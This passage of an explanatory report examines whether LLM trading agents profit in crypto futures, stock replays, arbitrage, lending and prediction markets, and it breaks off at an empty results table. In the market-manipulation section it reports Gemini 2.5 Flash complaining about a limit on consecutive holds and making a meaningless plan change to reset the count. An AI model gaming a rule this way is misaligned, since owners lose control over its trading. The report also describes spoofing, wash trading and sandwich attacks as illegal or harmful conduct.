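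Leverage also brings the risk of liquidation, in which the exchange closes the position because the margin is nearly gone. According to Hyperliquid's *Liquidations*, this happens when the trader's equity falls below half the margin needed to open a position at the maximum leverage for that asset. If the maximum is 40 times, the threshold is 1.25% of the position's value. For a long position opened at price *P*₀, with a threshold of *m*, the exchange liquidates at

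*P* = *P*₀ × (1 − 1/*L*) / (1 − *m*).

| Leverage | Price fall that causes liquidation (*m* = 1.25%) | Round-trip fees as a share of margin, at 0.05% each way |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 19.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 times | 8.9% | 1% |
| 20 times | 3.8% | 2% |
| 40 times | 1.3% | 4% |

An agent can be right about the price over a week and still lose its margin on the first day. With isolated margin, Hyperliquid counts only the money set aside for that trade, but with cross margin it compares the value of the whole account with all the open positions, so one bad trade can use up the money behind the others.

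### Two fleets of agents

Barton and colleagues work for DX Research Group, which built both systems they studied. That gave them a reason to want good results, so their negative findings are more credible.

The first system ran for 21 days, from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Users put 4,984 ETH into 3,505 vaults, accounts in which an agent traded for the owner. The agents all used the same open-weight Qwen model and decided about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or wait. They traded 12 memecoins, tokens whose value depends mostly on internet attention, and paid a 2.3% fee on each swap. After an agent bought a token, its price had to rise by almost 4.8% for the agent to break even when selling.

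Only 16.2% of the vaults made a profit, and the median vault kept about 49% of its value. Owners still withdrew 92% of all the ether deposited, so the larger vaults probably lost a smaller share of their money or traded less of it. The fee was deliberately harsh, and the organisers periodically eliminated the weakest token, so these results are little evidence of how the same agents would do in a more normal market with lower fees.

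The second system is more informative about forecasting. From 8 June to 15 August 2026, between 500 and 599 agents traded about 100 perpetual futures at live Hyperliquid prices. Most had a simulated $10,000, though a few users risked small amounts of real money. Barton and colleagues compared the agents with 1,961 human traders on Hyperliquid. In the last four days, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades and the human traders on 50%. Over a week, 15% of active agents made a profit, compared with 53% of the human accounts. The comparison covers only a few days, and the human sample may favour successful traders because it came from the exchange's leaderboard.

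Over the longer period from 8 June to 26 July, the agents lost $217,000 at a standard fee and would have lost $148,000 with no fees. These figures probably understate the losses, because the simulation charged no slippage or funding and liquidated positions later than Hyperliquid would have. When Barton and colleagues divided the agents by trading style, prompt or starting date, no group had a clearly positive return. An agent's ranking in one period also barely predicted its ranking in the next, so users could not have profited by moving their money to the recent winners.

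Much of the loss came from agents using the same leverage in calm and volatile markets. Median leverage was 5 times in both, although prices moved almost six times as much in volatile markets. Liquidations affected only 3.2% of the 6,400 positions studied but accounted for 74% of gross losses. Most liquidations came from agents that followed recent price movements and traded at the highest frequency setting, though these agents opened only about 11% of positions.

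Asking the model to be careful didn't solve this. Agents that calculated their distance from liquidation before a trade still chose the same position sizes, and the exchange liquidated them more often than the others. The researchers calculated that automatically closing every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position, mostly by preventing liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules they tested would have made the fleet profitable.

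A better model may not help much either. In a separate test, Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations to three models, including Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's strongest. They found no measurable difference in the quality of the decisions, but the test cost $8.25 with Qwen3.7-Plus and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5, or about 2 cents and 49 cents per decision. An agent that decides every five minutes would cost about $5.70 a day with Qwen3.7-Plus and $141 a day with Claude Fable 5, and the latter is 1.4% of a $10,000 account. A replay can't show what a model would earn in a live market, though, and newer models could still do better.

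### Market return and skill

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tried to separate agents' skill from the gains that come simply from holding assets that rise. In finance, beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, and alpha is the return left over after subtracting what the market and other common factors would have paid. Wang estimated both from each agent's daily returns:

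agent's return above cash = alpha + *b*₁ × market + *b*₂ × company size + *b*₃ × growth + *b*₄ × momentum + noise.

Each *b* measures the agent's exposure to that factor. Growth here means the extra return on the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100, and momentum means the extra return on recent winners.

The agents traded 56 large US stocks in three replayed periods: most of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Six models from four companies made 91 runs in total. In each run, the agent began with $100,000, made decisions after every fifth trading day and could hold up to 10 stocks. Trading costs included a fee of 0.05% and a charge that grew with the size of the order. Wang compared the agents with SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, and with simple trading rules.

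| Period | SPY | Best model's average | Trend-following rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, to 11 November | +12.1% | +8.1% | +19.0% |
| 2022 | −18.6% | +1.4% | −5.9% |
| 2020 | +17.2% | +25.4% | +67.4% |

In 2022, all six models did better than SPY on average, and two made small gains. This isn't necessarily evidence of skill, because the agents kept more than half their money in cash that year. A portfolio with half its money in a market that falls 18.6% loses only about 9.3%, even without any trading skill. In 2020, the agents moved into cash at the wrong time. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

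None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any one run, because an agent would have needed an alpha of roughly 14% a year to reach significance. The average alpha is more informative, at −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, where an agent without skill would rank at the 50th.

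The trend-following rule beat every model's average in 2026 and 2020, but its 2020 figure calls for some caution because Wang's list contained companies that are large today, many of which did exceptionally well after 2020. Holding all 56 in equal amounts would have earned 40.1% in 2020.

Reading the news didn't seem to help. Two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines or attached them to the wrong companies. But the agents followed instructions well. A rule about holding cash in uncertain markets cut the share of one model's money held in stocks by 30 percentage points. An owner who already has a profitable strategy could therefore use an agent to carry it out.

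Wang's study covers small or mid-size models and shares in well-known companies, where professionals compete intensely. Crypto markets may have more mistakes for an agent to exploit, but the losses on Hyperliquid don't suggest that the agents there found them.

### A study that reported profits

In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) reached the much more optimistic conclusion that agents can trade profitably and consistently beat buying and holding. They tested four agent designs, each with five language models, on bitcoin, ether and the shares of Tesla and the drug company BioMarin. From 1 August to 30 September 2025, each agent made one decision a day for each asset, using live prices and simulated money.

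The paper's results don't support the word "consistently". The table shows how many of the 20 combinations of design and model earned more than buying the asset on the first day and holding it.

| Asset | Return from buying and holding | Agents that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | +0.66% | 2 of 20 |
| Ether | +18.56% | 5 of 20 |
| Tesla | +46.88% | 0 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.89% | 16 of 20 |

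All five successes with ether came from one design, HedgeFundAgent, which earned exactly 39.66% with every model, so they are one result counted five times. BioMarin was the only asset that lost value, so an agent could beat it by staying out of the market. The researchers have a better case on risk. One agent earned 40.83% on Tesla, less than the shares themselves, but with smaller swings in value. However, this was the best of 20 attempts.

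The formula for returns leaves out trading fees. At Hyperliquid's base rate, an agent that switched between long and short 20 times would have paid about 1.8% of its position in fees. That is a large part of the 4.4 percentage points by which the best bitcoin agent beat buying and holding. The formula also gives a return of zero on any day the agent chose to hold, although the paper describes holding as keeping the existing position.

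Two months is too short to distinguish skill from luck in any case. Ether's price moved so much that if an agent had tossed a coin each day to go long or short, its final return would have had a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. HedgeFundAgent's 39.66% return is slightly more than one standard deviation above zero, and roughly one coin-tossing agent in eight would do as well. The same design lost 29.15% on Tesla and 9.09% on bitcoin. With four assets, one or two large gains among several losses are unsurprising.

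### Alpha Arena

Alpha Arena had a smaller sample but used real money, and it introduced a much wider public to the idea of language models as traders. In its first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, the six models traded futures on six cryptocurrencies. Two made money and four lost heavily.

Sources give different final balances for the losing models. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the figures shared by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives percentage returns, which are converted to dollars in the table.

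| Model | Founder's figure | From Sina's returns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,470 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,734 |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that GPT-5 lost 63%, which agrees with Sina. ForkLog adds that the contest's website showed worse results than the founder's figures, but Sina's figures are better for Claude and Grok. Nof1's own account predates the end of the season and has no final balances, so the exact losses remain uncertain. The overall result varies little, since the models together turned $60,000 into either $42,300 or $43,200, a loss of 28% to 30%.

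The models' trading styles differed considerably. Sina reports that Qwen made only 43 trades, while Gemini made 238 and lost money to fees and slippage. Claude rarely bet on falling prices. Azhang later told ForkLog that Nof1 had deliberately made the task hard by giving the models little more than series of numbers, which language models handle poorly.

The next season, numbered 1.5, began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that tracked US technology stocks, in four contests with different instructions. Nof1 gave each model $10,000 per contest, or $320,000 in total. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that the models together lost about a third of the money and that only six of the 32 accounts made a profit. Grok 4.20 won, with an average gain of 12%. According to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok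 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*, it made money in all four contests, which leaves only two profitable accounts among the other seven models.

Season 2 had not started by late November 2026. Nof1 plans to run it for longer, with web search and more time for the models to reason. Business Standard also cites the blogger Jim Moran, who counted 11 such trading contests. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

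Profitable agents could be missing from public contests. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues that whoever finds a profitable strategy will keep quiet about it. This is plausible, since a trading method usually earns less once others copy it. But it gives an ordinary owner no reason to expect a profit from a publicly available agent.

### Skill, luck and the length of a test

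On 20 October, when the bitcoin trade described earlier was about to close, Claude's account was up 23%, slightly more than Qwen's winning return at the end of the season. Two weeks later Claude had lost between 31% and 42% of its original money, so anyone who judged the models on 20 October would have overrated it.

A simple formula shows how long a fair test would need to be. Let *S* be an agent's true yearly return above its comparison portfolio, divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. After *T* years, the result will typically be about *S* × √*T* standard errors from zero. Researchers usually look for at least two, so the test needs about

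*T* = 4 / *S*² years.

An agent with an *S* of 1, which would please most professional investors, would need four years, and one with an *S* of 0.5 would need 16. To stand out in a 17-day season, an agent would need an *S* of more than 9.

Adding competitors makes the winner's skill even harder to judge. If 20 agents have no skill and each independently has a 5% chance of looking skilled, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Grok's four wins are also weaker evidence of skill than wins in four different periods would be, because all four contests covered the same two weeks.

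Additional trades reveal less about an agent's skill than their number suggests, because positions opened on the same day tend to rise and fall together. Barton and colleagues found that treating each trade as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too small. Small differences in timing also add luck to the results. When they ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, one lost $88 and the other gained $21. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model with different random seeds finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while only 8.7 points separated the best model from the worst in 2026.

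Replaying old markets allows many more tests, but the model's training data may include what happened. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how individual stocks had moved in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. Misdated news can also create false profits. A simple rule for trading on headlines earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched news to prices by calendar date, so that it traded on some evening announcements at that afternoon's price. With the correct publication times, it lost 0.07% per trade.

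### Market manipulation

An agent can also make money by misleading other traders, but this is illegal whether a person or a program places the orders. In the United States, the Commodity Exchange Act bans manipulating the price of a commodity, and the federal futures regulator treats bitcoin and ether as commodities. In the European Union, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation bans manipulation of tokens that trade on a platform there or for which someone has requested a listing.

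Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel before anyone accepts them. An agent might place several large orders to buy a token it already owns, wait for others to raise their bids, then sell to them and cancel its own orders. Wash trading means trading with oneself to make a market look busy, for example by passing a token back and forth between two wallets under the same control.

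Under the EU regulation, an agent's trading counts as manipulation if it buys a token, publishes an opinion about it, for example on social media, and profits from the effect on its price without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. The regulation also bans trading on inside information, such as an unannounced exchange listing that an agent finds in its owner's email.

Moving the price isn't illegal in itself. The $10,000 purchase in the earlier example raised the pool's price by about 10%, but the agent was only buying ether. An agent may also cancel an order because conditions have changed. In the first of the two fleets, 1,544 agents bought the same token within an hour. They used the same model and saw similar data, so this could easily happen without any plan to raise the price. The purchases could have been manipulation if one operator had arranged them to create a false impression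 of demand.

The US ban on spoofing depends on intent, a test that is difficult to apply to software. The EU rules also cover orders likely to give a misleading signal, unless the trader had a legitimate reason. An owner who never mentions spoofing could still have a legal problem if an agent told to maximise profit learns that spoofing works.

Telling an agent to obey the rules may not be enough. In one of Nof1's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed to hold its positions at most three times in a row. Its reasoning included complaints about the limit, and it made a meaningless change to its trading plan to reset the count, then went back to holding. The spending limits described earlier wouldn't catch manipulation either, because each order can be small and go to an approved exchange. The trading software needs separate checks that block trades between the owner's own wallets, flag repeated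 cancellations and stop the agent from posting about tokens it holds.

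## Arbitrage, liquidity provision and lending

The agents in the trading tests mostly did badly because they couldn't predict prices well enough. Some ways of earning money on a blockchain don't require predicting prices. Arbitrage means buying a token in one market and selling it in another where the price is higher. A liquidity provider deposits tokens in a decentralised exchange's pool and takes a share of the trading fees, while a lender deposits tokens for others to borrow at interest. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that blockchain protocols as a whole hold more than $100 billion in deposits.

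### A price gap between two pools

Suppose two constant-product pools trade ether for USDC and each charge a 0.3% fee. The first holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, so its price is $2,000 per ETH. The second holds 1,000 ETH and 2,040,000 USDC, so its price is $2,040. An agent pays $7,000 into the first pool, gets 3.477 ETH and sells it to the second for about $7,048.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gain at the quoted prices (2% of $7,000) | $140.00 |
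| Fees to the two pools | −$42.30 |
| Slippage | −$49.60 |
| Gas for two swaps at April 2026 prices | −$0.40 |
| Left before paying for a place in the block | $47.70 |
| Payment to the block builder, at 61% | −$29.10 |
| Agent's profit | $18.60 |

The 61% is the average from a study of a related kind of arbitrage, described below. A larger order wouldn't help, because $7,000 is already close to the most profitable size for this gap.

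The agent can put both swaps in one transaction, which either completes in full or has no effect beyond the gas fee. *The Origins of MEV* (2026) calls this atomic arbitrage and gives a real example from the Polygon network that earned $0.24. The agent can also borrow the $7,000 through a flash loan, which requires no collateral because the same transaction must repay it. The agent therefore needs very little capital, but the same is true of its competitors.

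Price gaps of 2% are also rare. In *When AI Agents Meet MEV*, Ye, Xu and Wu (2026) compared two ether pools on Ethereum over 10-second windows and found an average gap of 0.049%. The pools charged fees of 0.01% and 0.05%, so trading in both would cost 0.06%, more than the average gap.

### Paying for a place in the block

Only one trader can profit from a given price gap, usually the one whose transaction comes first in the block. On Ethereum, specialised traders called searchers send their transactions to builders, which assemble blocks and bid to have a validator publish them. Searchers attach a payment to get a good position in the block. The profit available from choosing and ordering transactions is called maximal extractable value (MEV).

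Suppose the price gap is worth $47.70 to the agent and $45 to its closest rival, whose program uses more gas. The rival can offer the block builder up to $45, so the agent has to offer slightly more and keeps less than $2.70. Builders also bid against each other to have the validator choose their block, so much of the money goes to the validator. An agent can keep a large share only if it finds an opportunity its rivals miss or can trade more cheaply.

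Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, measured this division for arbitrage between decentralised exchanges and centralised ones such as Binance. From August 2023 to March 2025, 19 searchers took $233.8 million from 7.2 million trades. They paid about $144 million (61%) to builders and kept about $90 million, less than 0.04% of the amount traded. The researchers estimated the centralised exchange trades from prices because they couldn't see them, so the true profits were probably lower.

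Three searchers took 73% of the revenue over the whole period and about 90% by early 2025. One of them, the trading firm Wintermute, made a median profit of only $1.65 per trade. Smaller searchers often earned more per dollar by trading less common tokens, but this may still be a risky approach for a new agent, since seven of the 19 searchers had stopped by October 2024.

An independent agent may also be bidding against a company with a stake in building the block. Wu and colleagues describe Wintermute and another leading searcher, SCP, as integrated with particular builders. In *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that two builders produced 87.7% of builder-made blocks by September 2024. They also identified 75 streams of transactions that went largely to favoured builders and supplied about 71% of builders' trading-related revenue.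 *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) attributes 87% of builder-produced blocks on BNB Smart Chain, a rival network, to a small group.

On the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, gas costs so little that bots send transactions without knowing whether a price gap exists, leaving the contract to check prices when it runs. Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* that only 6.3% of such attempts on Base and 12% on Optimism ended in a trade, compared with 95.8% on Ethereum. A successful trade on Base therefore has to cover the gas for about 15 failed attempts. In early 2025 these bots used more than half of all gas on both Base and Optimism.

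Price gaps between Base and Arbitrum, another of the cheaper networks, seem too small to profit from most of the time. Ye and colleagues calculated that a $10,000 trade between the two would be profitable in 63% of 10-second windows, at a cost of $0.70, but that cost appears to cover only gas and the transfer between networks. The cheapest pools in the study charge 0.01% per swap, so the two swaps add $2 and raise the gap needed from 0.007% to 0.027%. Only about a tenth of the windows had a gap that large, and slippage would make even fewer of them profitable.

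Other traders can also profit from an agent that trades predictably. In a sandwich attack, a bot sees a pending purchase, buys the same token first and sells it immediately after the victim's purchase has pushed up the price. Ye and colleagues simulated an attacker who studied an agent's last 20 trades. The attacker correctly predicted the time and route of the next trade in 100% of cases when the agent followed a fixed pattern, and in 54% when the agent varied its behaviour moderately.

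### Using a language model to write the program

A language model usually needs seconds to work out a trade, and by then a faster program will have made it. *EVAGE* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore had GPT-5.4 agents write arbitrage programs in advance. For the simplest kind of pool, one program typically planned a trade in 0.16 milliseconds. Even the slowest program took no more than 658 milliseconds in 90% of cases.

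One agent coordinated three others that collected data, planned trades and tested the results against copies of past blockchain states. The system reproduced six published strategies, developed five variants, and adapted strategies to other exchanges and networks, for less than $60 in model costs. Dividing the work seems to have helped, since the system's programs made 31.17 BNB in simulated profit on 10,000 blocks of BNB Smart Chain, compared with 3.81 BNB for a single agent's programs on the same blocks.

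The model can clearly write working code cheaply, but it is much less certain whether the code would make money. Wen and colleagues assumed unlimited capital, no rivals and no payments to builders, and describe the resulting revenues as upper bounds.

Another problem with their main example of an improved strategy is that its reported profit depends on which ether price is used. After someone sold a large amount of ether to a pool, the original program bought some of it back for a reported profit of 9.80 ETH. The improved version spent eight times as much and reportedly made 71.32 ETH. Both figures value ether at that day's rate of about $2,876, but the pool's price just before the large sale was only about $2,596. The improved program paid an average of $2,597. At the pool's earlier price, it would have made a small loss, while the original would have gained about 0.9 ETH. The agents had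 apparently optimised the program for a daily price that may not have been available to any trader.

Choosing where to trade may not need a language model. In 180-day simulations by Ye and colleagues, a short formula that learned which routes between networks tended to succeed made $2,627 on average, while choosing at random lost $135. The formula beat a simpler rule, which always took the route with the highest estimated profit, in only 57 of 100 runs.

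### The law on reordering transactions

Ordinary arbitrage between two pools brings their prices back together and involves no deception. Sandwich attacks are harder to justify because they deliberately give another trader a worse price. An owner who asks an agent for a profitable MEV program could get either, since the strategies from Wen and colleagues' agents included several kinds of sandwich attack.

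The main American criminal case concerned two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who took about $25 million from sandwich bots in April 2023. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* explains that the brothers ran a validator and waited until it was due to publish a block. They then placed eight purchases as bait, and several bots prepared sandwich attacks around them.

Normally, an intermediary called a relay reveals a block's contents only after the validator has signed a commitment to publish it unchanged. The brothers sent a deliberately faulty signature, which the relay failed to check properly, and it revealed the bots' transactions. The brothers then built a new block in which large sales replaced their bait purchases. The bots bought as planned, the brothers sold to them at the inflated price, and the bots were left with almost worthless tokens.

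Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related offences in May 2024. Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025 after the jury deadlocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). She acquitted them on 16 November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. The acquittal probably ends the criminal case, because prosecutors generally can't appeal when a judge acquits for lack of evidence after a jury deadlocks.

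A fraud conviction required a material misrepresentation, and Clarke found none. The brothers promised the bots nothing by making the bait purchases, and the faulty signature did not influence the relay, because the relay never checked the false parts. Protos' *Code is Law* quotes her description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She stressed that she wasn't deciding whether the conduct was moral or whether it broke laws the brothers hadn't been charged under.

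The defence had pointed to the case of Avraham Eisenberg, who borrowed millions of dollars from the lending service Mango Markets against nearly worthless collateral. DL News reports that a judge acquitted him of fraud in part because Mango had no terms forbidding what he did. Neither case offers an agent's owner much protection, because many exchanges do have terms of use, other courts may disagree, and victims can still sue. A sandwich attack could also be unlawful in the EU even if it involved no false statement, because the EU's ban on market manipulation is separate from American fraud law.

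### Supplying tokens to a pool

A liquidity provider earns fees from traders but loses money to arbitrage. When the market price of ether rises, arbitrageurs buy ether from the pool at the old, lower price until the pool's price matches the market's. The provider ends up with less ether and more of the other token.

Under the constant-product rule *xy* = *k*, a pool with a price of *P* holds *x* = √(*k*/*P*) ETH and *y* = √(*kP*) USDC, so it is worth

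*xP* + *y* = 2√(*kP*).

If the price changes to *rP*, the pool is worth 2√(*krP*). The original tokens would have been worth *xrP* + *y* = (1 + *r*)√(*kP*) outside the pool. Compared with simply holding them, the provider's result before fees is

2√*r* / (1 + *r*) − 1.

The table shows a deposit of 1 ETH and 2,000 USDC, made when ether costs $2,000.

| Ether price | Value if held | Value in the pool | Difference |
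|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 10% | $4,200 | $4,195 | −0.1% |
| Doubles | $6,000 | $5,657 | −5.7% |
| Quadruples | $10,000 | $8,000 | −20% |
| Halves | $3,000 | $2,828 | −5.7% |

This is often called impermanent loss because it disappears if the price returns to its starting point, but it becomes permanent if the provider withdraws before then.

For small changes, the formula is close to −*z*²/8, where *z* is the proportional change in price. Ye and colleagues estimated ether's daily volatility at 3.74% from September 2025 to March 2026. At that volatility, a provider loses about 0.0175% a day on average, or 6.4% a year, and needs that much in fees to match someone who held the same mix of tokens. Fees cover the loss if daily trading volume is at least 5.8% of the pool's deposits with a 0.3% fee, or 35% with a 0.05% fee.

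On an exchange that allows concentrated positions, such as Uniswap version 3, a provider might cover only prices from 17% below the current one to 21% above it. While the price stays in that range, the provider earns about 11 times the fees that the same money would earn if spread across all prices, but also loses about 11 times as much. *Improving DeFi Accessibility through Efficient Liquidity Provisioning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that once the price leaves the range, the provider holds only the less valuable token and earns no fees.

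Better-funded rivals can also take some of the fees. Some bots add a lot of liquidity just before a big trade and remove it right after, so they collect most of that trade's fee while exposing their money only briefly.

The evidence on returns is discouraging, though far from complete. Drossos and Kannengießer (2025) analysed 700 days of Uniswap data in *Automated Market Makers* and write that providers often lose money because they lack guidance on strategy. Another 2025 paper with the same main title simulated a $100,000 deposit from January 2023 to November 2024 and found that fees failed to cover the loss from price changes under at least some settings. Narrow ranges required frequent, costly moves, but they were much more profitable under a rule that reduced the number of moves. An agent that often adjusts its range may therefore do worse than one that rarely does.

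### Lending

A lending contract pools deposits of a token such as USDC and lends them to anyone who posts enough collateral. It can't pursue a borrower who doesn't repay, so the collateral has to be worth more than the loan.

The interest rate usually rises automatically with the share of deposits on loan. Depositors receive

borrowing rate × share on loan × (1 − the protocol's cut).

If borrowers pay 6%, 80% of deposits are on loan and the protocol keeps 10% of the interest, depositors earn 4.3%. The rate can change with every transaction, so a high rate today may be gone next week. If nearly all deposits are on loan, depositors may have to wait to withdraw.

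Suppose a borrower posts 10 ETH as collateral when ether is worth $2,000 and borrows $12,000, and the contract permits liquidation once the debt exceeds 80% of the collateral's value. That happens when ether falls below $1,500. Anyone may then repay part of the debt and take collateral worth slightly more. With a 5% bonus, someone who repays $6,000 receives $6,300 in ether. An agent could try to earn these bonuses, but it would compete with the same fast programs that pursue arbitrage.

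Lenders lose money if the collateral's price falls too quickly for liquidators to keep up, or if the contract accepts a false price for it. The contract may also have a bug that lets a thief take the deposits. If the yearly chance of losing everything is *p* and the interest rate is *i*, the expected return is

(1 − *p*)(1 + *i*) − 1.

At 4.3% interest, a 2% chance of total loss cuts the expected return to about 2.2%, and a chance of just over 4% eliminates it.

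A language model could compare lenders, read announcements about changes to collateral rules, and warn its owner about problems. It is less suited to emergencies, which a simple program can handle by repaying a loan when the price reaches a set level.

If an agent finds rates one percentage point higher than its owner would have found, it earns an extra $100 a year on $10,000. If it costs $5 a day to run, it would need to manage $182,500 to break even. An agent that checks rates once a week would cost far less to run and might find most of the same opportunities.

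## Betting on prediction markets

Prediction markets might suit a language model better than price charts and interest rates, which make little use of its main skill, reading. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so a trader who understands the news and the contract's small print better than others can profit. Two of the best-known platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, together handled an average of $1.6 billion a day in August 2026, according to Dagens PS's *Ett slutet nätverk dominerar PolyMarket*.

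### A contract that pays one dollar

A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A No contract does the opposite. If Yes costs 40 cents, traders collectively put the chance of the event at about 40%.

Prices come from an order book, a list of the prices at which traders are offering to buy or sell. Suppose traders are offering to sell 100 Yes contracts at 40 cents, 200 at 42 cents and 500 at 45 cents. An agent that wants to buy 400 immediately has to take the 300 cheapest and another 100 at 45 cents. It pays $169, an average of 42.25 cents each.

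The agent can wait for the outcome or sell early at the best price a buyer is offering. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models betting with real money, reports that this price is often 2 to 5 cents below the lowest selling price. On Kalshi, an agent that owns Yes contracts closes its position by buying No contracts. A Yes and a No together are always worth $1, so the exchange cancels the pair and pays out the dollar at once.

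Polymarket's main platform runs on the Polygon blockchain. Its contracts are tokens that an agent can buy and hold with its own wallet. Polymarket also has a separate exchange for US customers. Kalshi is a conventional exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. It keeps customers' balances in its own records, so an agent has to trade through a customer's account.

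Fees vary by platform and market. In 2025, Kalshi's standard fee for an order that filled immediately was

0.07 × price × (1 − price)

per contract, which is about 1.7 cents at a price of 40 cents. Polymarket long charged nothing on most of its markets but has since introduced fees on some, so an agent should look up the fee before each bet.

### Who decides the outcome

Kalshi decides the outcome of its own contracts using the source named in each contract's rules. For a contract on New York's highest temperature, for example, that source is a National Weather Service report.

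Polymarket's smart contracts get the outcome from an oracle, which for most markets has been a service called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it within a short period. If someone does and the dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote on it. The smart contract that holds the bettors' money then receives the result and pays the winners. Some markets' rules also allow a 50–50 split, in which Yes and No shares each pay 50 cents.

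An agent betting on a prediction market has to predict what the people applying the market's rules will decide, which can differ from what the news reports. In June 2025, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, went to a NATO summit in a black outfit that many news outlets called a suit. Polymarket had a contract on whether he would wear a suit before July, and after a long dispute it paid those who had bet No.

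Such disputes are especially dangerous for an agent that buys nearly certain contracts. If an event has already happened and Yes still costs 96 cents, the agent can gain 4 cents or lose 96. It loses money on average if the chance of the contract resolving to No is above 4%.

### Expected gain and the size of the bet

Suppose Yes costs $0.40 and an agent estimates the probability at 0.50. On average, a contract will pay $0.50, so the agent expects to gain 10 cents on a 40-cent stake, or 25% before fees. In general, the expected gain as a share of the stake is

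probability / price − 1.

Kalshi's 2025 fee would reduce the 25% expected return to about 20%. Without the fee, paying an average of 42.25 cents, as in the order-book example, would reduce the return from 25% to 18%.

If the true probability is 0.38, the same bet loses 5% on average. The agent can't tell the two cases apart by repeating the calculation, because its estimate is 0.50 in both. It needs some reason to think it knows more than the people who set the price.

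It also has to choose how much to stake. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives the stake that makes a bankroll grow fastest in the long run if the estimate is correct. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give a general version for bets at any odds. For a $1 contract, it simplifies to

share of funds to stake = (*p*_est − price) / (1 − price),

where *p*_est is the agent's estimated probability. In the example, the agent should stake 0.10 / 0.60 = 16.7% of its funds. If it has $1,000, it stakes about $167 and ends up with $1,250 if it wins or $833 if it loses. One win and one loss leave it with about $1,042, a growth rate of 2.1% per bet.

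The next table shows what happens when the agent follows the rule with a wrong estimate. The price is $0.40 throughout.

| Agent's estimate | Share of funds staked | Long-run growth per bet if the true probability is 0.50 | If it is 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 8.3% | +1.6% | −0.9% |
| 0.50 | 16.7% | +2.1% | −2.8% |
| 0.60 | 33.3% | 0% | −9.3% |
| 0.70 | 50% | −6.5% | −19.5% |

An agent that estimates a probability of 0.70 when the true probability is 0.50 is right that the contract is underpriced, and each bet has a positive expected gain. But it stakes so much that its losses outweigh its wins, and it eventually goes broke. Underestimating the probability does much less harm. With a true probability of 0.50, staking half the correct amount keeps about three-quarters of the growth. Grady and colleagues note that Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse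 races, deliberately staked less than the full Kelly amount to allow for errors in his estimates.

The simple rule also assumes that the agent makes one bet at a time. Ten contracts on temperatures in the same heatwave are closer to one large bet than to ten small ones, so the agent should stake less on each.

An agent waiting for a contract to pay out also gives up what it could earn by using the money elsewhere. A contract that costs 97 cents and is certain to pay $1 in a year earns 3.1%, less than the 4.3% in the earlier lending example.

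### Prediction Arena

The most direct evidence on whether language models can make money this way comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which the company Arcada Labs ran from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Six models each received $10,000 to bet on Kalshi, and from 9 February they also bet real money on Polymarket.

Every 15 to 45 minutes, the software sent each model the current prices, its open positions and its recent results. The model could search the web, save notes and place bets. Under its instructions, it had to estimate a bet's expected gain first and place the bet only if that gain was positive. It could put no more than 15% of its account into any one market. Zhang and colleagues valued open positions at the price a buyer was currently offering, so contracts that nobody wanted to buy couldn't inflate a model's results.

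| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Share of settled Kalshi positions that won | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
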